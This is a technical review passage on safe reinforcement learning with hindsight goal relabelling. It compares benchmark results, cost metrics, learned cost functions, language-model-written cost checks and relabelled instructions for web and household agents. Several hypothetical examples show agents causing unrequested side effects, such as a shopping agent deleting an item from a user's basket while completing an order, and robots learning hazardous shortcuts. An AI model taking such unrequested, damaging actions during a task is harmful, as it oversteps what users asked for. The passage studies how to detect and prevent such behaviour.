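The random training data doesn't seem to explain the cost in the second benchmark, although Cao and colleagues say the recovery policy is sensitive to it. When they tested RbSL on the same kind of task, reaching, with only random data, its average cost was about 0.2 per episode. The two costs use different scales, but 36.2% of an attempt would total 0.2 only if the attempt lasted less than one step.

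Li and Zitnik also mixed in expert attempts from the earlier study, up to 30% of the data. More expert data generally made the methods more cautious and less successful. With the 0.24 box and 30% expert data, AM-Lag's cost fell from 45.7% to 32.3% and its success rate from 96.4% to 83.3%. RbSL still had a higher cost than RADT at every mixture they tested, so random data can't be the whole explanation for the difference.

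#### A rival team's baselines

RbSL may also have performed below its potential because a competing team trained it. The maze results give some reason to suspect this. RbSL's success rate was 17.5% with three regions, 76.8% with four, 5.3% with five, 75.5% with six and 0.2% with seven. Something in the training setup probably went wrong for the odd numbers, since difficulty can't explain why RbSL did so much better with six regions than with three, and the results varied too little between training runs for one unlucky run to be the cause.

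The arm results show no such breakdown, and the team built its code on the published RbSL code, which makes a basic mistake less likely. But RbSL's costs at the larger widths were very close to WGCSL's, for example 57.1% against 58.8% at 0.20. RbSL's goal policy is based on WGCSL, so similar costs would be expected if the recovery policy rarely took over. A switching threshold that suited solid obstacles could be too high for a passable box.

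The rule for choosing which version of each model to test may have added to the gap. The team saved and evaluated versions of each model during training, then kept the one with the lowest cost among those whose success rate was within 5 percentage points of the best. This prevents a model that stands still from looking safe, but it also discards cautious versions. If a version of RbSL had reached 92% of its goals and hardly ever entered the box, the rule would have rejected it in favour of one that reached 99%.

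The solid-obstacle explanation fits WGCSL's results well, because WGCSL has no other protection. It remains plausible for RbSL, but faulty training or a poor threshold could have had the same effect. AM-Lag shows that attempts to move through the box don't have to spoil the training data. It learned from the same kind of random movements as RbSL, and its penalty kept it out of the smallest box almost entirely.

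### Total cost and cost per step

Cao and colleagues added up the cost over an episode, while Li and Zitnik divided it by the number of steps. Li and Zitnik did this because their early tests showed that an agent could keep its total cost low by rushing straight through the hazard. A slower agent that only skimmed the edge could spend just as many steps inside, even though it had tried harder to go round.

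Dividing by length creates the opposite problem, because extra steps outside the hazard lower the score without making the path any safer.

| Path | Steps | Steps in the hazard | Total cost | Cost per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rushes through the middle | 5 | 3 | 3 | 0.60 |
| Skims the edge slowly | 40 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Clips a corner | 10 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| Clips a corner, then wanders | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

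Rushing through the middle has a lower total cost than skimming the edge, but a higher cost per step. The last two paths have the same total cost, but one wastes 40 steps, which reduces its cost per step to a fifth of the other's.

The right measure depends on the hazard. If an arm passes through radiation, the total time inside matters, and time spent elsewhere afterwards doesn't reduce it. If the hazard is a glass, one touch may be as bad as ten, so the useful figure is the share of attempts in which the arm touches it. A per-step average suits cases where a longer trip naturally involves more exposure, such as the share of a drive spent in roadworks.

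Measuring cost per step rather than per episode could affect the comparison between WGCSL and RADT. WGCSL favours quick routes, so its episodes are probably shorter, which raises its cost per step for a given total. At a width of 0.16, its cost per step was about nine times RADT's. Episodes lasted at most 50 steps, so the totals could be equal only if WGCSL typically reached the goal in about five steps and RADT used nearly all 50. That difference would be extreme, but ruling it out would require average episode lengths.

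Li and Zitnik also ended maze runs at the first violation and counted those runs as failures. With seven regions in the U-shaped maze, 59.1% of RADT's runs failed this way, as did 56.3% of AM-Lag's and 62.1% of RbSL's. RADT's 12.7% cost per step does not show that more than half of its runs included a violation.

This failure rate apparently doesn't count runs that stay out of the regions but never reach the goal, so it needs to be read alongside the success rate. With three regions, RbSL failed in only 34.8% of runs, but it reached 17.5% of its goals in the ordinary test.

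### Isolating the effect of relabelling

Neither benchmark compares two agents that differ only in how they judge relabelled attempts. WGCSL and AM-Lag differ in whether they use the cost, but they also learn differently. WGCSL mainly copies actions, while AM-Lag estimates their value.

Li and Zitnik came closest to such a test when they switched off one part of RADT's relabelling. They kept the relabelled goals and the label for whether each attempt had avoided the box, but used the boxes present during the attempts instead of choosing boxes afterwards. At a width of 0.16, the cost rose from 4.9% to 37.2%, while success fell only from 98.9% to 98.3%.

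Choosing the boxes in hindsight clearly helped RADT. But the experiment doesn't show that relabelling goals causes unsafe paths, because both versions relabelled goals. The experiment also removed the deliberate placement of boxes inside bends in the path, so the benefit may come partly from better examples.

A direct test would hold the network, the learning method and the recorded attempts fixed, and change only how a relabelled attempt counts. For a copying method such as WGCSL, there could be three versions:

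1. Every relabelled attempt counts as a success.
2. The program drops any relabelled attempt whose path to the new goal enters the box.
3. The program keeps every attempt but adds a flag to the goal that records whether the path entered the box.

For a value-learning method, the equivalent experiment would compare a version that keeps the recorded cost of each relabelled step with one that drops it. In both cases, the difference between the two versions would measure the effect of ignoring the path.

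An agent trained without relabelling would be a poor control on random data. Yang and colleagues found that such agents learned to reach almost no goals, and an agent that reaches no goals can have a very low cost. The comparison would need to use expert data, from which an agent can learn without relabelling, or compare costs only between agents with similar success rates.

An experimenter could test the explanation about solid obstacles by training each agent twice, once with a passable box and once with a solid one. If attempts through the box make WGCSL unsafe, the version trained with the solid box should avoid the passable box much better than the other. It might not, since training RADT on clean examples without the label hardly reduced its time in the box. A copying method may also need information about which paths were wrong.

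## Can unacceptable paths be recognised when no cost function exists?

Both benchmarks had a predefined hazard, but most of the damage that a household robot or web agent can do has not been defined in advance. People may still recognise a bad attempt when they watch it, or be able to describe the danger in a sentence, and researchers have found ways to turn both kinds of knowledge into a cost function. For agents that follow written instructions, a language model can also write a new instruction to fit a finished attempt, and in doing so may detect damage that nobody listed. All of these methods can miss violations, and an attempt with a missed violation still counts as a success.

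### Learning a cost from accepted and rejected attempts

In *TraCeS*, Low, Gong and Kumar (2026) learn a cost from yes/no judgements on recorded attempts. In their example, a car may leave its lane at low speed to avoid an obstacle, but not at high speed on a clear road. A fixed cost for time outside the lane would be wrong in one of these cases, but someone watching can still judge whether the drive was acceptable.

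Each judgement covers an attempt up to some step. The label is 1 if no violation has happened by that step and 0 otherwise, so once it is 0 it stays at 0. If an attempt is labelled 1 at step 20 and 0 at step 40, the first violation happened somewhere from step 21 to step 40, but the labels do not identify the exact step.

To find it, a neural network gives every step a factor $p_k$ between 0 and 1, and the predicted probability that the attempt is still acceptable at step $t$ is the product of the factors so far:

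$$\hat{P}(\text{no violation by step } t) = \prod_{k=0}^{t} p_k.$$

A factor near 1 means the step barely changed the prediction. If a four-step attempt has factors of 1, 1, 0.1 and 1, the probability falls to 0.1 at the third step and stays there. The network also keeps a running summary of the earlier steps, so the same action can have a different factor later in an attempt.

Training adjusts the factors so that the product matches the labels. With $y$ as the label, it minimises

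$$-\,y \log \hat{P} - (1 - y)\log(1 - \hat{P}).$$

An accepted attempt pushes all its factors towards 1, and a rejected attempt pushes the product towards 0. A step that is common in accepted attempts therefore keeps a factor near 1 even if it also occurs in rejected ones, and the low factors go to steps that occur mostly in rejected attempts. This works less well if the rejected attempts are all alike. If they all took the same short route and no accepted attempt used any part of it, the labels on whole attempts could not separate the hazard from the harmless cells next to it.

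Low and colleagues then define the cost of a step as $\tilde{c}_t = -\log p_t$, which is 0 for a factor of 1 and 2.3 for a factor of 0.1. Multiplying the factors corresponds to adding the costs, so any standard method for constrained decision problems can use them. The designer chooses the share $d$ of attempts that should be acceptable, which sets the limit on the average total cost at $-\log d$, or about 0.105 for $d = 0.9$.

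The limit on average cost is stricter than the target for average probability. Suppose nine attempts in ten have a predicted probability of 1 and the tenth has 0.1. The average probability is 0.91, which meets the target, but the average cost is 0.23, more than twice the limit.

#### Results with hidden costs

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated movement tasks. They used the simulator's true cost, which had a limit of 25 per episode, only to label attempts and measure results. With 1,000 labelled attempts per training run, the average cost was below 25 on all 12 tasks, compared with two tasks for a simpler method given the same number of labelled attempts. The learned cost also tended to peak near the step where the true total cost crossed the limit.

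The agents gave up some reward in return, earning 1,657 on one walking task compared with 2,682 for an algorithm that had access to the true cost.

The labelling was also more intensive than one might expect from the figure of 1,000. On the running robots, each labelled attempt had a label every 20 steps, or 50 labels in a 1,000-step episode. When Low and colleagues labelled 5,000 attempts only once each, at the end, the average cost exceeded the limit on two of four tasks and reached 50.8 on one.

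In a small test, a human labeller watched 100 attempts per training run and marked whether a simulated robot fell over within 150 steps. The trained robot stayed up in 20 of 30 test attempts, compared with 15 for a rival method that assumes the limit is known and 10 for the simpler method.

#### Adding the learned cost to relabelled goals

The simplest way to combine this method with goal relabelling is to store the learned cost with each step and keep it when the goal changes. A copying agent ignores costs, so the program could instead drop any relabelled attempt whose predicted probability of being acceptable is too low, or add that prediction to the goal as a label.

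The cost of a step depends on the steps before it, though, so recorded costs can be wrong when the relabelled attempt starts partway through a recorded one. Suppose a person tolerates 25 bumps and the arm makes 30. The learned cost peaks around the 26th bump. If the program relabels only the stretch from the 20th bump to the 30th, that stretch has 11 bumps and is acceptable, but it would keep the peak from the full recording. The program would have to run the network again from the start of the stretch. A value-learning agent would also need the running summary in its state, for the same reason that it needs a hazard flag.

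Low and colleagues did not try this combination. They trained their agents with PPO-Lagrangian, a constrained method that learns only from fresh attempts, whereas hindsight relabelling depends on reusing old ones. A combined method would also have to recompute the costs of old attempts, because the network keeps changing during training.

### Writing a cost function from a description

The labelling in TraCeS requires data that include some bad attempts to reject. *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline* (Xue, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) considers offline data with few or no violations, because the people who collected the data stopped the robot before anything went wrong. Its method, PROCO, starts from an ordinary-language description of the constraint.

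A language model receives this description and an explanation of what the numbers in the state mean, and writes a cost function that takes a state and returns 0 or 1. The prompt requires the function to be stricter than the description, so that states close to danger also count as unsafe. The program then tests the function on up to 100 known unsafe samples and on the safe data. The function must flag every unsafe sample and may flag only a limited share of the safe data. If it fails, the program sends the errors to the language model and requests another version.

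A cost function alone doesn't reveal every danger in such data. A robot sliding towards a wall too fast to stop is not touching anything, so its state is safe, but no action can prevent the crash. PROCO finds such states by imagining what would happen next. It learns a model of the environment from the recorded steps, starts from recorded states, and predicts a few steps ahead with some random noise in the actions. It keeps the imagined paths that end up violating the constraint and uses them to estimate

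$$V_h^*(s) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t}\, h(s_t),$$

where $h$ is positive in unsafe states and zero or negative elsewhere. If $V_h^*(s)$ is positive, even the most careful policy will reach an unsafe state from $s$.

Xue and colleagues removed every unsafe step from the training data, added PROCO to three existing offline methods, and tested them on 17 simulated tasks with a cost limit of 1. Each cell shows the result without PROCO, then with it.

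| Base method | Tasks within the limit | Average cost | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| FISOR | 0, then 15 | 10.70, then 0.60 | 0.50, then 0.14 |
| CAPS | 1, then 12 | 4.96, then 0.69 | 0.38, then 0.11 |
| LSPC | 2, then 8 | 6.99, then 1.44 | 0.38, then 0.19 |

The large fall in reward is hard to interpret, since the original agents earned much of their reward while breaking the constraint. Safety got worse when Xue and colleagues left out the imagined violations, the instruction to be strict, or the tests of the cost function. Agents were also less safe when the language model was DeepSeek R1 rather than o4-mini or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

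PROCO still depends on someone describing the danger. A description that mentions only walls will not produce a cost for broken glass, and no description helps if the state doesn't include the glass.

#### Using PROCO in hindsight

PROCO would fit goal relabelling more easily than TraCeS does. Its cost function takes only a state, so the program can apply it to any recorded step, whatever the goal. $V_h^*$ depends on whether any policy could stay safe, not on what a policy pursuing $g$ would do, so one estimate of it could serve every goal.

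The relabelling program could use $V_h^*$ to reject substitute goals from which disaster is unavoidable, such as the spot the robot reached at full speed just in front of the wall. The program should not relabel the imagined violations as successes. PROCO already keeps them out of the policy's data, but a shared replay buffer would put them back. Xue and colleagues did not test PROCO with relabelled goals.

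### Instructions written after the event

A language-model agent receives its goal as a written instruction, so relabelling means writing an instruction that its finished attempt satisfies. *Distilling Internet-Scale Vision-Language Models into Embodied Agents* (2023) describes the central challenge as finding a function from states to instructions. This function is the achieved-goal map $\varphi$ that outputs sentences.

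Suppose a shopping agent is told to order a blue shirt but orders a red one, and also deletes a kettle from the user's basket along the way. A labeller given only the outcome may write "Order a red shirt", which makes the deletion part of a correct demonstration. A labeller given the whole attempt could reject it or write "Delete the kettle and order a red shirt", which hardly anyone would request.

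Older web-agent methods already gave the labeller more than the outcome. In *BAGEL* (2024), the labeller receives the first and last web pages, every sub-task in between and a summary of the changes. It must write an instruction to which every sub-task contributes. The instruction should therefore cover the deletion, but this requirement also pushes the labeller to invent a purpose for needless steps. In *NNetNav* (2024), the labeller works from descriptions of what changed during the attempt, so it can mention the deletion only if one of those descriptions includes it.

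*Path-level Hindsight Instructions for Semantic Exploration in Vision-Language Navigation* (2026) contrasts its instructions, which describe a robot's whole path, with earlier methods that mainly relabel terminal states. If a robot wanders through a bedroom on its way to the kitchen, such an instruction can mention the bedroom. The robot then no longer learns the detour as a way to obey "go to the kitchen". But an accurate description of the path doesn't establish that the path was acceptable.

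#### Rewriting the attempt

*Sample-Efficient Online Learning in LM Agents via Hindsight Trajectory Rewriting* (Hu, Van Durme and colleagues, 2025) introduces ECHO, a method that changes the path along with the goal. A language model writes a short workflow for a goal that the agent could have reached, and ECHO stores it as text in the agent's memory. For example, if an agent that has to slice an apple picks up a knife, drops it and then grasps the apple, ECHO can produce a workflow for grasping the apple that leaves out the knife.

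In ECHO's gridworld test, the language model first summarises the attempt, with instructions to omit redundant actions, and then writes goals and workflows from the summary. In a second test, where the agent has to gather information from simulated colleagues, the model writes them directly from the attempt. Neither version checks for side effects.

Editing a path creates a new problem, because nobody has tried the edited version. When Hu and colleagues gave 40 gridworld workflows back to the agent, it reached the goal with 34. Two of the six failures came from impossible steps.

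When two workflows reach the same goal, ECHO keeps the shorter one. This resembles the preference for speed that strengthens hazardous shortcuts, since a workflow without "ask the owner first" is shorter than one that includes it.

In the gridworld, ECHO earned 80% more reward than the basic agent. With the simulated colleagues, it needed about 1.6 fewer messages per question. Hu and colleagues did not measure side effects.

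#### Filtering the attempts

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) keeps the recorded path and changes only the instruction. In one example, an agent compares seven suppliers and picks one just above the price cap. The comparison was sound, so *AgentHER* reuses the attempt as a demonstration for a request it does satisfy.

The program first sorts failures by severity. It discards attempts with major errors, such as invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool, and keeps those with minor ones. Breaking a condition in the request counts as minor, and attempts that did so made up 30.7% of the failures on WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on simulated websites. Treating a broken condition as minor is reasonable when the condition is a price cap. An attempt that causes damage is discarded only if the program recognises the damage as a major error. In its simplest form, the check looks for keywords in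 the record, so a deletion that produced no error message could pass.

One language model then writes the new instruction from a summary of what the agent achieved, and a second checks that instruction against the whole attempt. If the two never agree, the program can still accept the first model's best instruction with lower confidence.

The check requires evidence in the attempt for every claim in the instruction, but the instruction does not have to account for everything in the attempt. "Order a red shirt" passes because the agent ordered one, and deleting the kettle does not contradict the instruction. A check in the other direction would test whether the attempt changed anything the user did not request.

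Human raters judged 97.1% of the accepted WebArena examples valid. A small model trained on them succeeded on 26.5% of new tasks, compared with 17.8% when trained on successful attempts alone. These figures measure whether the instruction fits and whether the agent completes its task. Ding doesn't report the number of side effects, which may have risen, fallen or stayed the same.

Relabelling can also reverse the lesson an agent takes from an attempt. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) builds a store of written advice from past attempts. The same behaviour leads to notes on "what went wrong" if it is labelled a failure and on "what to do" if it is relabelled a success. A warning about the kettle could therefore become a recommendation, though the original failure would still supply its own note.

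### A safe and an unsafe action from the same situation

A relabelled success contains no alternative to the actions the agent took. In *SafeBranch*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2026) supply one by training household agents on pairs of actions from the same moment. The agents act on images and written instructions. In one task, the agent has to put a peach on a dirty plate. Placing the peach straight away completes the task, but the safe choice is to wipe the plate first.

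They build each pair from one of the agent's own unsafe attempts:

1. Rules that come with the benchmark detect a violation.
2. A second model, the critic, finds the step responsible and writes a short hint.
3. The simulator returns to that step, and the agent proposes a new action with the hint in its prompt.
4. The program deletes the hint and stores the old and new actions as alternatives in the same situation.
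5. A language model rejects the pair if the new action depends on facts that only the hint contained, fails to fix the violation, or does not help with the task.

Training then makes the safe action more likely relative to the unsafe one. Lee and colleagues call the pair in step 4 "relabelled", but they mean only that the hint is gone. The goal stays the same, so this is not hindsight goal relabelling.

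They compared four agents on 32 household tasks.

| Training | Tasks completed | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 1 |
| Copying safe actions | 19 | 7 |
| Comparing whole attempts | 21 | 0 |
| Comparing actions in the same situation | 19 | 9 |

Most of the improvement came from having good safe examples, since copying alone raised the number of safe completions from one to seven. Comparing paired actions added two more. This is a small difference on 32 tasks, and Lee and colleagues also used these tasks to choose which version of each agent to report. On a larger set of tasks with unfamiliar target objects, the agents completed 46.9% of tasks safely with paired actions and 43.4% with copying, a gap of 3.5 percentage points compared with about 6 on the smaller set.

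Comparing whole attempts worked badly, probably because two attempts differ in many ways unrelated to safety. A program that relabels goals would have the same problem if it compared a safe attempt with a reckless one only because both ended in the same place.

The pairs could be added to goal relabelling, but an action that is safe for the old goal may not serve the new one. The program would have to continue from the safe action and check that the agent can still reach the new goal. This also requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state, since broken glass in the real world can't be restored. SafeBranch detects only the kinds of harm that the benchmark's rules count as violations.

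### What a missed violation does to training

Learned labels can help a lot and still leave many bad examples. Suppose 100 attempts reach A, 90 through a hazard and 10 by a safe route, and a labeller rejects 90% of the hazardous attempts and 10% of the safe ones. Nine of each remain, so a policy that copies the accepted attempts goes through the hazard half the time, compared with 90% of the time without the labeller.

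Random labelling mistakes do less harm to a value-learning agent, because it averages the penalties. In the grid example, the agent chooses the safe route once more than 40% of the examples of the hazardous step carry the penalty, so a labeller that catches the hazard 90% of the time is accurate enough.

Systematic mistakes are worse, because if the labeller never recognises one kind of damage, the average penalty for it is 0 and the agent takes that shortcut every time. For example, a person may reject an attempt because a glass broke. If the state does not include the glass, a network trained on that label can only link the rejection to something else, such as the position of the arm.

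The available tests mostly cover random labelling mistakes. Low and colleagues flipped some of their labels at random. On a hopping robot, the average cost was 18.0 with clean labels, below the limit of 25, but rose to 33.9 with 5% of labels wrong, 27.3 with 10% and 49.0 with 20%. The other three tasks stayed within the limit with up to 10% wrong. They describe the method as robust to moderate noise, which is fair for those three tasks but not for the hopping robot.

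Ding's agent collects new failures in each round and retrains on everything accepted so far, so a side effect missed in the first round stays in the training data for later rounds.

Low and colleagues ask for new labels as the policy changes, so a person has more chances to catch a violation. To save effort, they choose the attempts whose estimated cost is most uncertain. An attempt that the network wrongly but confidently rates as safe is therefore unlikely to reach the person. Choosing every attempt at random pushed the average cost above the limit on two of the 12 tasks, so it is not a good substitute. A designer could keep the targeted choice and add a few random attempts, including some that the network rates as safe.
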